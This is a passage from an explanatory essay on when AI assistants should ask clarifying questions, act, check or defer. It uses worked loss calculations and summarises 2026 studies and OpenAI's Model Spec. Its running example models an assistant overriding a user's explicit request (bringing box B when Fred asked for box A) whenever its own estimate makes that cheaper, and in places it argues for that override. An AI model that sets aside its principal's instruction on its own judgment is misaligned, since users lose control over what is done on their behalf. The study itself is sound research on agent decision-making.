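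On questions about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795 out of 1, compared with 0.581 for a model that was trained only on example conversations and never asked for clarification. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, about three in five of the model's requests for clarification were unnecessary. Trained without the timing reward, it asked on only 17% of ambiguous questions. Trained without the reward for useful replies, it still asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were worse.

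*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents that use software tools. This approach also rewards questions for the information they recover.

The choice between training and calculation depends partly on how often the stakes change. Training CIGAsk's larger model took about 22 hours on eight high-end processors and needed labels for ambiguity, but afterwards the model asks or answers like any other. REVOIR needs no training, but with Llama 3.1 8B it used four to eight times as much text per conversation as the ordinary agent, most of it to simulate users and score possible answers. However, a designer can change the loss assigned to an error or a question at any time, starting with the next decision, so a pharmacy and a games website could use the same assistant with different numbers.

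### Adding the user's beliefs

None of these systems allows for a user who is wrong about the world. In REVOIR's tests, the simulated user is told that they know exactly what they meant. In Ask2Decide, the records are wrong and the operator is right, which is the reverse of Fred's situation. Rao and Daumé removed comments like "have you considered installing X?" from their data because these suggest a solution instead of asking for missing information. Such a comment could be the most useful one for someone whose request rests on a mistake.

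To cover mistaken requests, each hypothesis needs to include what the user wants, what they believe and what is true. Ruan and colleagues define mistaken requests in these terms, and *MindHelper* infers both beliefs and goals, but its robot uses them to decide when to step in, not to work out what a question is worth. For Fred's request for box A, with a 10% chance beforehand that the assistant is wrong about the diamond, the hypotheses would be:

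| What Fred wants and believes | Where the diamond is | Weight | Best box | Reply to "Which box do you want?" | Reply to "I think the diamond is in B; do you still want A?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the diamond, thinks it is in A | B | 67% | B | A | B, if he believes the assistant |
| Wants the diamond, knows it is in B, misspoke | B | 3% | B | B | B |
| Wants the diamond, thinks it is in A | A | 17% | A | A | A, unless he defers to the assistant |
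| Wants box A itself | Either | 13% | A | A | A |

Steps 3 to 7 then work as before, as long as the language model predicts each reply from what Fred believes rather than from what would serve him best. The last two columns then give the same results. The simple question catches only slips of the tongue, and the disclosing question works unless Fred ignores the assistant or defers to it.

Two details of REVOIR would need to change. The first is that the language model is instructed to merge interpretations that the same answer would satisfy. This saves effort when the request is only ambiguous, but it would merge the last two rows of the table, since box A is best in both. The people in those rows can reply differently when the assistant discloses what it thinks, so an assistant that merges them can't foresee that it might talk the first one into taking an empty box.

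When answering questions, REVOIR weights each interpretation by how well it fits the conversation, without separately estimating how common it is. After a request for box A, a misinformed diamond-seeker and a collector of carved boxes would get the same weight. If those were the only two hypotheses, p would be 0.5, whereas the earlier figures for an assistant that is certain about the diamond put it at 0.86. The assistant should ask Fred in either case, but if it can't reach him, using 0.5 would lead it to hand over box A instead of box B. To avoid this error, it would need estimates of how often people are misinformed and how often they want something unusual, which a conversation with one user can't provide.

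CIGAsk might be easier to adapt. It rewards a question according to whether the user's reply points to the right answer. If the right answer is defined as what the user would want if they knew the facts, a question that only gets the user to confirm their mistake would earn little or no reward. But the training would need simulated users who sincerely hold false beliefs, defend them and sometimes give them up too easily. It would also need users with unusual but sound requests, or the model could earn rewards by treating every odd request as a mistake.

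## Stakes and reversibility

CIGAsk's timing reward doesn't depend on the stakes, but an assistant that weighs losses should take the stakes into account. Multiplying all three of Fred's losses by the same number doesn't change which choice is best. But a question takes about as much of his time whether the box holds a diamond or a sandwich, so we can hold c, the loss from asking, at 2 and change only L_C and L_O, the losses from wrongly complying and wrongly overriding.

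| L_C and L_O | Comply if p is below | Override if p is above | Threshold if Fred can't be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (never ask) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 and 30 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 100 and 300 | 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.75 |

The size of the losses affects whether the assistant should ask. At a tenth of the original stakes, a perfect answer reduces the expected loss by at most 0.75, so asking is never worthwhile when it adds a loss of 2. At ten times the original stakes, the assistant should ask unless it is almost certain either way. At p = 0.94, for example, it should override Fred at the original stakes but ask him at ten times those stakes, when overriding has an expected loss of 18. The two-way threshold, which applies when asking is impossible, stays at 0.75 because it depends only on the ratio of the losses.

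Higher stakes widen the ask region less when answers are unreliable. If one in ten answers to the disclosing question is wrong, the ask region runs from 0.42 to 0.89 at the original stakes and from 0.27 to 0.96 at ten times those stakes. However high the stakes, the region stays within 0.25 to 0.96, because outside that range neither answer would change what the assistant should do. At p = 0.98, for example, Fred's insistence would lower p only to about 0.84, and the assistant should still hand over box B.

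### Errors that someone can undo

Reversibility usually changes one loss more than the other. Suppose Fred opens whatever he gets immediately, and the assistant can fetch the other box if he objects. The loss from a wrong override might then be 3 instead of 30. With L_C still at 10, the two-way threshold falls to 3/13, or about 0.23, and the assistant should override without asking once p is above 0.33. At p = 0.70 it should bring box B, with an expected loss of 0.9 compared with 2 for asking. This assumes that fetching the other box also restores Fred's say in the choice, which someone who shares Feinberg's view of personal sovereignty would dispute.

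Whether an error can be undone is not enough to fix its loss. Someone also has to notice it in time, and it may do harm before they do. If n is the chance that someone notices in time, u the cost of undoing the error, h the harm done in the meantime and L the loss if nobody undoes it, then:

expected loss from an error = n × (u + h) + (1 − n) × L

For a wrong override of Fred, let L = 30, u = 2 and h = 1.

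| Chance that Fred notices | Resulting L_O | Threshold if he can't be reached | Override without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 16.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

If Fred misses one wrong override in ten, the one he misses does more harm than the other nine together. Adding an undo button may therefore help little if errors are still hard to see. The harm done before an error is reversed can also be the largest part of the total. A bank may refund a mistaken payment in full after a month, but by then the customer may have missed the rent.

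### Acting first and being corrected

Asking a question carries a penalty of c = 2 even when the assistant was not about to make an error, whereas a correction carries a penalty only after an error. Acting first is therefore better than asking if the probability of an error times its expected loss is less than c. This is why REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it.

REVOIR's simulated users could recognise a wrong result because they knew what they had meant, but a misinformed Fred may not be able to. If the assistant complies, he gets the box he asked for and has no reason to be suspicious until he opens it. If he opens it at once and swapping it means a total loss of 3, complying at p = 0.70 has an expected loss of 2.1, about the same as asking. If he posts the box unopened to his fiancée, the expected loss is the full 7.

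Wrong overrides are easier to notice, because Fred asked for box A and is holding box B. But he also gets box B when the override is right, and he may send it back if he still thinks the diamond is in box A. Suppose half of the mistaken people do this without looking inside. Each of them loses 12 (2 for the swap and 10 for the empty box). At p = 0.70, the expected loss from overriding then rises from 0.9 to 5.1, above the loss of 2 from asking a question that gets a true answer. A correction can rest on the same false belief as the original request, so an assistant that always accepts corrections will undo some correct overrides.

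The assistant can reduce this problem by explaining itself as it acts: "Someone moved the diamond to box B, so I've brought that one. Box A is still here if you want it." If one person in ten again responds wrongly, as with the disclosing question, the expected loss at p = 0.70 is about 2.6, compared with 3.6 for asking first. Acting first does better because most people are happy with box B and don't have to answer. It would lose this advantage if the assistant could not take box B back.

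### The value of keeping a choice open

Sometimes the assistant can wait for better information without asking. Suppose Fred thinks box B is empty and asks the assistant to throw it out today. The assistant puts the chance that the box contains his diamond at 0.2. Throwing out the diamond has a loss of 10. If the box is empty, keeping it for good has a loss of 3, and keeping it for a day has a loss of 1.

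If the assistant compares only throwing box B out and keeping it for good, the expected losses are 2 and 2.4, so it throws the box out. But Fred is going to open box A tomorrow, and will then know where the diamond is. Keeping box B until then has an expected loss of only 0.8, because the assistant can still throw it out if it is empty. The chance to decide later with better information lowers the expected loss of keeping the box by 1.6. Economists call this reduction an option value, or more exactly a quasi-option value.

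The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in the 1970s about building on wild land. A planner who compares the expected benefits of building and preserving, but ignores what they will learn later, will build too readily, because preserved land can still be built on while built-up land is hard to restore. The same holds for files, messages and boxes. The option has no value if the assistant will learn nothing relevant, and little if it could easily get the box back from the rubbish. In Fred's case the option also makes a question unnecessary, since the penalty for waiting a day is smaller than the penalty of 2 for asking him.

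### When a check is worth making

An assistant can also decline to act until someone else has resolved the matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, study this choice for agents that rely on stored information. In their example, an agent remembers a shipping address it saved sixty days ago. With the same confidence in the address each time, the agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and should not send the valuable item if it can't confirm the address.

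A proven result describes how an agent's best choice changes as the loss from an error grows. The agent believes with probability p that a premise of its action is false. Acting on a false premise has a loss of θ, and declining to act has a loss of κ whether the premise is true or false. The agent can make one check, which adds a loss of c and gives the right result with probability r > 1/2. For fixed p, κ, c and r, there are two thresholds on θ. The agent should proceed below the lower threshold, check between the two, and decline without checking above the upper one.

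Suppose p = 0.2, r = 0.9, c = 1 and κ = 10. Of every 100 such actions, 80 rest on a true premise and 20 on a false one. The check confirms 72 of the true premises and wrongly confirms 2 of the false ones. It rejects the other 26, of which 18 are false. If the agent proceeds when the check confirms the premise and declines when it doesn't, its expected loss has three parts:

- 1 for the check
- 0.26 × 10 = 2.6 for declining
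- 0.02 × θ for acting on the false premises that the check missed

Checking has a total expected loss of 3.6 + 0.02θ. Proceeding without a check has an expected loss of 0.2θ, and declining without a check has a loss of 10. Checking is therefore the best option when θ is between 20 and 320. Proceeding is better below that range, and declining is better above it.

| Loss from acting on a false premise (θ) | Proceed | Check first | Decline |
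|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 300 | 60 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 11 | 10 |

In the top row, the check is useless because the agent should proceed whatever the result. Even after a rejection, the chance that the premise is false is 69%, and 69% of 10 is less than the loss from declining. In the bottom row, the check is useless because the agent should decline whatever the result. Even after a confirmation, 2 of the 74 confirmed premises, or 2.7%, are false. With θ at 1,000, proceeding has an expected loss of 27, so the agent should still decline, and running the check only adds 1 to the loss.

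A more reliable check stays worthwhile at higher stakes. If it were right 99% of the time, the upper threshold would be about 3,470 instead of 320. If it were always right, there would be no upper threshold in this example. Wang and colleagues show that a perfect check is worthwhile at any stakes as long as it costs less than (1 − p) × κ, which is 8 here. Two checks that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would raise the upper threshold to about 2,380. Asking Fred twice would not have this effect, because he will answer from the same belief both times.

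Fred's ask region persisted as the stakes rose because both of his losses grew together and the assistant had no safe option. Here, the loss from declining stays at 10 while the loss from an error grows. If the assistant can keep both boxes at a fixed loss, it also has a safe option, and asking can become pointless as the stakes rise if the answers are unreliable.

In this model, the false premise is in the agent's records, but the record may have come from Fred. If he told the assistant last month that the diamond was in box A, asking him again only checks what he remembers, and the assistant would have to look in the box to find out whether the diamond is there. If Fred would say "yes" whether or not the diamond is there, his answer has an average reliability of at most one half, which is too low for the result to apply.

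### Tests of checking according to the stakes

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a program that examines each action before an agent carries it out. It identifies the stored facts the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and chooses checks by their value of information. It lets the action proceed only if the remaining risk is low enough.

The researchers tested AMV-Guard in two simulated environments. In ToolSandbox, agents send messages and change device settings. The agents stored facts in one session, and in some cases the researchers then changed the environment without telling them. AppWorld has 100 tasks that involve changing data in apps, each run once with accurate memories and once with stale ones. The static version in the results below had the same information as AMV-Guard but chose its checks in advance and did not revise them after seeing a result.

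| | ToolSandbox: harmful actions let through | ToolSandbox: checking cost | ToolSandbox: tasks completed | AppWorld: harmful actions let through | AppWorld: checking cost | AppWorld: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Always check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| Static version | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
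| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard did 34% less checking than the static version, yet it let through every safe action proposed and no harmful ones. Harm still occurred in 7% of all runs because some agents had misunderstood the task or planned badly, which checking memories doesn't prevent.

The AppWorld results are weaker. AMV-Guard let through fewer than half as many harmful actions as an agent that always proceeded, but it blocked about 30% of safe actions and completed fewer tasks. The test had only 100 tasks, so the small differences between AMV-Guard and the static version could be due to chance. It used only the part of the system that decides whether to check and when to stop, so it provides little evidence about how well the whole system transfers.

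A separate test kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each level. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss ones and 63% of the high-loss ones. A version that ignored the size of the loss checked 16% of cases at every level. In the high-loss cases, that version let harmful actions through 64% of the time, while AMV-Guard let none through. But in the medium-loss cases, both versions let harmful actions through 64% of the time. A rule that weighs losses will accept many errors if its designer sets the loss from them too low.

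The experiments also show a problem with the shortcut of considering one question at a time. On development data, AMV-Guard let only 17% of safe actions proceed when it looked one check ahead, because it often found no single check worth making and declined. When it could also consider pairs of checks, it let all the safe actions proceed. Fred's assistant had the same problem with the goal and grounds questions, and it was common in these experiments.

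These harm rates cover only what the simulators measure. Wang and colleagues note that the simulators leave out damage to reputation, delayed effects and later burdens on people. Such losses are often the hardest to reverse, and someone would have to enter them by hand.

### A larger loss or a restriction

The calculations so far treat an irreversible error as a larger loss. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, instead use reversibility to restrict which responses are available. Their system sorts each action into one of four classes: read-only, reversible, irreversible, or "compensable", meaning that someone can make up for the action afterwards. It can then carry out the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), ask for clarification, request human approval or abstain. It can use the sandbox only for actions that are reversible or allow a trial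 run, and it can request approval only for compensable or irreversible actions. Within these limits, the system picks the response with the lowest total of remaining risk, computation and interruption.

A simulation tested CASEL in 20 runs of 120,000 actions each, with the actions grouped into sequences of 20. The main measure was the share of sequences with at least one serious error, which was 7.0% for CASEL and 14.8% for a system that had the same responses available but ranked actions only by how likely they were to fail. A simpler system, which multiplied the chance of failure by the size of the consequence and gave the riskiest actions the strongest response allowed, did slightly better at 5.8%. But it sent 12.6% of actions to a human for approval, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

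When Zhang and colleagues removed the part that depends on reversibility, the figure rose to 15.5%. This also removed the sandbox and human approval, leaving only verification. They assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors in place, compared with 15% for a sandbox and 4% for approval, so a large increase was to be expected. The simulation therefore supports matching the response to the action, but doesn't show whether a restriction works better than a larger loss.

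We can compare the two using Fred's case. Suppose a wrong override can't be undone and has a true loss of 300, but the designer entered 30. At p = 0.94 the assistant overrides him, calculating an expected loss of 1.8 when the true expected loss is 18. A rule against irreversible overrides without asking would have limited the loss to 2. When Zhang and colleagues halved every estimate of how serious an action's consequences were, the share of sequences with a serious error rose from 7.0% to 18.8%.

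A restriction is safer when the losses are uncertain, but it applies equally to large and small losses. Deleting a spare copy of a photo is irreversible but almost harmless, and an assistant that asked every time would incur a loss of 2 to avoid one close to zero. A designer can combine the methods by applying the restriction only above a set level of harm. For example, in the CASEL simulation, irreversible actions were eligible for human approval only if their estimated consequence was at least 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

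### How much it costs to go back

Both methods need a way to decide what counts as reversible. Most purchases are reversible in principle, but a return may take weeks. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a budget k. An action is reversible within that budget if, whatever its outcome, the agent can return to the state it was in before the action at a cost of at most k.

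The paper defines the budget in two ways. A "weak" budget finds the lowest cost of a successful way back from each outcome, then takes the largest of these costs. A "strong" budget requires a plan that is guaranteed to get back, and takes the most that plan could cost. The gap between them can be large, as in the example of a shopping agent, where returning an item costs 10 and every other step costs 1.

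Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1. If the addition succeeds, the agent can remove the item, and if the product has become unavailable, the agent can search again. Placing an order is harder to reverse. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and put it back in the cart, which requires a budget of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return it first, and the required budget is 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. But putting the item back in the cart may fail any number of times, so the strong budget has no upper limit, even though the agent is sure to succeed eventually. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat actions with a small strong budget as less serious and ask a human before taking actions without one.

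That rule is cautious because an unlikely run of bad luck can determine its result. The models contain no probabilities, so they can't give an average cost. If each attempt to put the item back had an even chance of working, reversing a shipped order would cost 14 on average, which is much closer to the weak budget than to the strong one. An assistant that minimises expected loss would use 14 for u, the cost of undoing the error, in the formula above. It would still need to estimate the chance that the user notices the wrong order and the harm done before then, because neither budget includes these.

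### Published guidance for AI models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, combines both approaches. Within the task the user has approved, the assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider a backup or a trial run. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters. OpenAI's preferred reply proposes archiving the emails instead and showing the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving has almost no downside and lets the user delete the emails later.

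According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the assistant should weigh avoiding irreversible actions against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and well. This is closer to assigning irreversible actions a larger loss than to restricting them.

OpenAI has a separate rule for messages in which the user may have made a mistake: the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything that could have bad consequences. OpenAI's examples are a forgotten "not" and contradictory details that suggest the user mistyped or misremembered something. These are mostly slips, and OpenAI doesn't say that a question about a false belief like Fred's should include the missing fact.

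The assistant must not take actions outside the agreed task without approval, even if they seem to be in the user's best interest. If Fred has only authorised the assistant to fetch box A, it must not bring him box B unasked, however high p is. If he said "get my diamond out of box A", the answer is less clear, because OpenAI also wants the assistant to consider the purpose of an instruction, not just its wording.

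OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The email example from 2025 has the same weakness, because archiving has so few drawbacks that almost any weighting of the losses would favour it. The example gives no guidance for cases where the reversible option has serious drawbacks.

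## The cost and timing of interrupting

So far c, the loss from asking Fred a question, has been a fixed 2. It includes the time he takes to read and answer, the concentration he loses, the delay to the task while the assistant waits, and the drop in his willingness to answer the next question carefully. All of these can vary with when the assistant asks and how many other assistants are asking him questions.

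### Measuring the parts

The time a user spends answering is the easiest part of an interruption to measure. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), AI agents rewrote six programs in another programming language. The user stepped in 29 times, for roughly five minutes each time.

Regaining concentration can take much longer. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After an email alert, people who switched to their email spent about 9.5 minutes away before returning to any of the programs they had left. Those who had switched immediately then took another 16.5 minutes on average to get back to where they had been. For instant messages, the corresponding times were about 8 and 11 minutes. After 27% of alerts, more than two hours passed before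 people got back to the window they had been using.

These figures overstate the loss from a single question. People read other mail and did other work while away from their task, and without a comparison period free of alerts, we can't tell how often they would have left it anyway. But the figures suggest that counting only the time spent answering may leave out most of c.

A researcher can also ask people what they would pay to avoid an interruption. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, built a system that estimates how busy someone is from evidence such as typing, calendar entries and the sound of conversation. It then averages the amounts the person would pay in each state:

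c = Σ P(state | evidence) × (loss from an interruption in that state)

Suppose a question causes a loss of 6 if Fred is concentrating and 1 if he isn't. The expected loss from asking, c, is then 2 if there is a 20% chance that he is concentrating and 5 if the chance is 80%. At p = 0.86, overriding has an expected loss of 4.2, so the assistant should ask in the first case and override in the second, even though the request is the same.

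The system identified one person's state (low, medium or high cost) correctly 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common state. For a second person, the figures were 64% and 37%. These results are probably optimistic, because Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second slices and divided them at random between training and testing, so many test slices had near-identical neighbours in the training data. When they tested each person's model on the other person's data, it did worse than always guessing the most common state.

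The loss from delay depends on how long Fred takes to reply and how much each hour of waiting harms the task. If he is free to answer in half of all hours, the average wait is two hours. The delay may do no harm if the assistant has other useful work to do.

The hardest effect to measure is how much repeated interruptions wear users down. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. People may have tired of approving steps, but Anthropic interprets the change as growing trust. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

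We can represent wear as a rise in the rate of wrong answers. If one in ten of Fred's answers to the disclosing question is wrong, asking at p = 0.70 has a total expected loss of 3.6. If a run of trivial questions makes him careless and one in five is wrong, the loss rises to 5.2. The extra 1.6 falls on later questions, so an assistant that considers only the current one will ask too often. Researchers could measure wear by mixing in questions with known answers and checking whether people make more errors as they are asked more questions.

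### Asking now or waiting

If Fred is concentrating, the assistant can wait for a better moment. Suppose he has asked it to pack box A for posting, p is 0.70, and c will fall from 6 to 1 when he finishes what he is doing. If the request is mistaken, each minute of packing wastes 0.5. If the assistant starts packing and waits t minutes to ask, it reduces c by 5 but wastes an expected 0.7 × 0.5 × t, or 0.35t. It should wait if Fred will be free within about 14 minutes and ask now if he won't. It can wait longer if it starts with the address label, which is the same for both boxes.

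To make this choice, the assistant has to predict when Fred will be free. Horvitz and Apacible's system sorted the time until the next low-cost moment into five ranges. It chose the right range 61% of the time for one person and 69% for the other. Always guessing the most common range would have been right 35% and 65% of the time, respectively.

The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people finished paragraphs at a faster rate than usual before they switched to a message, presumably to make the work easier to resume. But people who delayed switching, by about 7.5 minutes on average, took just under 16 minutes to recover from an email, nearly as long as people who switched at once. Earlier experiments by Iqbal and Bailey, cited in the paper, did find slower recovery after interruptions at moments of high mental workload.

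### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues measured the other side of this trade-off. They took 84 tasks for AI agents from LHAW, an earlier benchmark whose designers had removed information from the instructions. They counted how many actions each model needed with the full instructions, then supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that many actions. A typical message said that the user wanted a CSV file. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing.

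The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two of the three task sets. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has code repairs.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (MCP-Atlas) | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Source of data (MCP-Atlas) | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
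| Goal (SWE-Bench Pro) | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Source of data (SWE-Bench Pro) | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Rules to follow (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal halfway through had usually committed to the wrong approach. An agent that didn't know where the data was could explore and sometimes find it, so it had less work to redo when the answer came late. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, every kind of information in the table still helped at 90%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification in the second half of a task does worse than none, but their figures support this in only a few cases. Each row covers 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be due to chance. In the third set, agents mostly failed even with full instructions, and timing made little difference.

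Later answers also meant more discarded work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents took an average of 0.7 unnecessary actions when the answer came at the 10% point and 10.4 when it came at the 90% point. Some actions counted as unnecessary may have been useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits.

In 300 further sessions, three models could ask a simulated user for help, and their instructions warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three are now old models, but *SWE-Clar* (2026) finds that timing still matters for agents that build software from a client's incomplete requirements. It compares agents that ask all their questions before writing code with agents that can also ask while coding. With one model, 30 of 100 tasks succeeded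 only when the agent asked everything first, and 7 succeeded only when it could also ask while coding. With the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. Agents that could ask while coding could also have asked early, so the extra freedom seems to have made them worse. *SWE-Clar* recommends that agents update their plans and existing code more explicitly when an answer changes an assumption.

In all these tests the instructions were incomplete. Fred's request is complete but mistaken, so his assistant may have less reason to suspect a mistake before it has done most of the packing.

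### Searching before asking

Sometimes the assistant can find the answer without Fred. His emails might mention that he needs the diamond for a ring. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search its records, ask, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Let R be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

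q(k) = Rα(1 − α)^k / [1 − R + R(1 − α)^k]

With R = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. The chance falls because each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

The model splits the loss from asking into a loss for notifying the person, a loss for the time they spend answering, and a loss for every period the task is delayed. In the paper's example, the answering loss and the delay loss are both 1, the loss from a search is 0.1, and the person is available in half of all periods. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left can follow a simple rule of searching until a certain number of searches have failed and then asking. That number rises with the notification loss.

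| Submission fee | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

At a fee of 1.5, searching first has a 30% chance of avoiding the fee, for an expected saving of 0.45. But it adds about 0.48 to the other expected costs, mainly because the person might have answered during the search if the agent had already asked. The agent should therefore ask at once. At a fee of 3, the expected saving is 0.9, so the agent should search first.

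Asking doesn't have to end the search. While the person is unavailable, the agent should keep searching as long as

q(k) × (answer fee + delay loss / a) > cost of a search

where a is the chance that the person is available in a given period. Here the bracket equals 3, and the agent should stop after five failures. The submission fee doesn't appear because the agent has already paid it. With a low fee, the agent therefore asks at once and keeps looking, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. With a fee of 60, it makes a sixth search before asking, because a success would still save the 60.

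An agent with other work to do can do better by asking sooner, because searching takes time away from that work, whereas the agent can keep working while the person answers. In another of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting the agent withdraw its question can have the same effect while lowering the total cost, in one case from 3.60 to 3.55. So an assistant that asks more often isn't necessarily using people's attention badly.

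In the model, search results are always correct. But Fred's notes may contain the same false belief as his request, so the assistant should look for the diamond in the boxes rather than rely on his notes, and use its question to find out what he wants.

### Several assistants and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, managed three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. When Fred answers one agent, the others have to wait, so c should include the delay to their tasks.

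Suppose two agents can do nothing until Fred answers their questions, and he is available in half of all periods. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 on one task and 1 on the other. Fred should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which causes a loss of 2. Wang and colleagues call this loss the "pairwise price of shared attention".

Answering questions in order of urgency isn't always best. In one example, an agent with an urgent task has a 75% chance of finding its answer by searching, and an agent with a less urgent task has a 10% chance. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent question first, which gives a lower expected total (6.10 rather than 6.14). If a third agent joins and its answer isn't in any record, the person should answer the less urgent question first (7.36 rather than 7.65), because the urgent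 agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to help the third. Since adding a third task can reverse the order of the first two, no score calculated from each task separately can always give the right order.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that adds these pairwise costs to the cost of each task on its own. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, compared with 1.24% for a policy that ignored the sharing and 30.9% for one that always asked. So for a few agents, the choice between searching and asking matters far more than the queue. The queue matters more as the numbers grow, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy's cost was 12% lower than that of the policy that ignored the sharing.

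They also tested the policy on language-model agents that chose suppliers and could ask a scripted person who always answered correctly. The policy saved 11% on average when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but the saving varied widely and there were only ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when the person was always available and searching was expensive.

One agent can also answer the others on the user's behalf. In the translation project, agents raised 125 problems, and an agent standing in for the user dealt with 96 of them. If each problem took the user five minutes, the remaining 29 would take about two and a half hours, compared with more than ten hours for all 125. But a stand-in that relies on what Fred has said would also repeat to the other agents his claim that the diamond is in box A.

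### How often agents ask in practice

Data from 2026 conflict on whether agents ask more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

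In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Ruan and colleagues drew their 100 sessions from the same collection. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between two user messages. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Baumann and colleagues note that the share of stops is much lower than Anthropic's. The two studies cover different users and months, and both rely partly on language models to classify what happened, so the gap may not reflect a change in the agent.

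Users in the *SWE-chat* sessions also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, with a correction, a rejection or a failure report. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. But a low rate of asking can be reasonable if corrections do little harm. Even if every pushback followed an error that a question would have prevented, acting first would still be better as long as a correction did less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a question. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so many of the corrections probably wasted little work. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and asking at the start of those turns could have saved far more.

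## Obeying or overriding an order when the assistant knows more

When Fred answers a question, the assistant still has to decide how closely it must follow his answer. In the models so far, the assistant updates p and then takes the action with the lowest expected loss, even if Fred asked for something else. It could instead commit in advance to doing what he decides. Several models examine when an assistant trying to serve someone should make that commitment and when it should disobey.

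*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and not booking is worth 0. If Rob lets Alice decide, and she knows what the hotel is worth to her, she accepts in 60% of cases. The hotel is worth 30 on average in those cases, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

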